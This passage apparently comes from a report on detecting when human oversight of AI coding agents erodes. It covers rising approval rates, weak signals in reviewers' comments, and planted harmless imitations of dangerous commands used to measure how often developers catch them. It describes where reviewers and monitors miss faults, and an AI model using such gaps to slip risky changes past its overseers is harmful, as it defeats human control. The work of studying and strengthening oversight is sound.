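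| Serious failures in total | Can rise, but only while the rate per run falls | Can rise while the rate per run stays the same | Change soon after a new default |

The first sign is harder to interpret now that auto mode is the default for many Claude Code users, because they no longer need bypass mode to avoid the prompts.

Approval rates are ambiguous without a measure of quality, as the study of GitHub reviewers shows. If a team's approval rate rises while later repairs stay rare, its agent may have improved, but if repairs rise too, the reviewers are probably missing more faults. Few teams can make this comparison today, because they would have to record which changes an agent wrote and trace each later fault back to the change that caused it.

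The wording of review comments is a poor early sign that oversight is eroding. In the analysis by Yu, Liu and Zhang, approval tended to change before the technical detail of comments did, so a manager who waited for the comments to get worse would notice too late. Their best model for distinguishing a reviewer's early comments from later ones scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for labeling every comment "late". Approval also rose gradually, so a monthly report may never show a change large enough to alarm anyone.

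Planted failures avoid the problem of unknown quality because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Companies could repeat Anthropic's experiment by occasionally showing their own developers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. A team of ten that planted one command per developer each week would take ten weeks to collect 100 results. Even then, if the developers caught about 14 of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. The test may also change the detection rate it measures. People in the flight simulator watched a variable system more closely than a constant one, so developers who expect a fake dangerous command every week might catch more of the real ones than a team that never runs the test.
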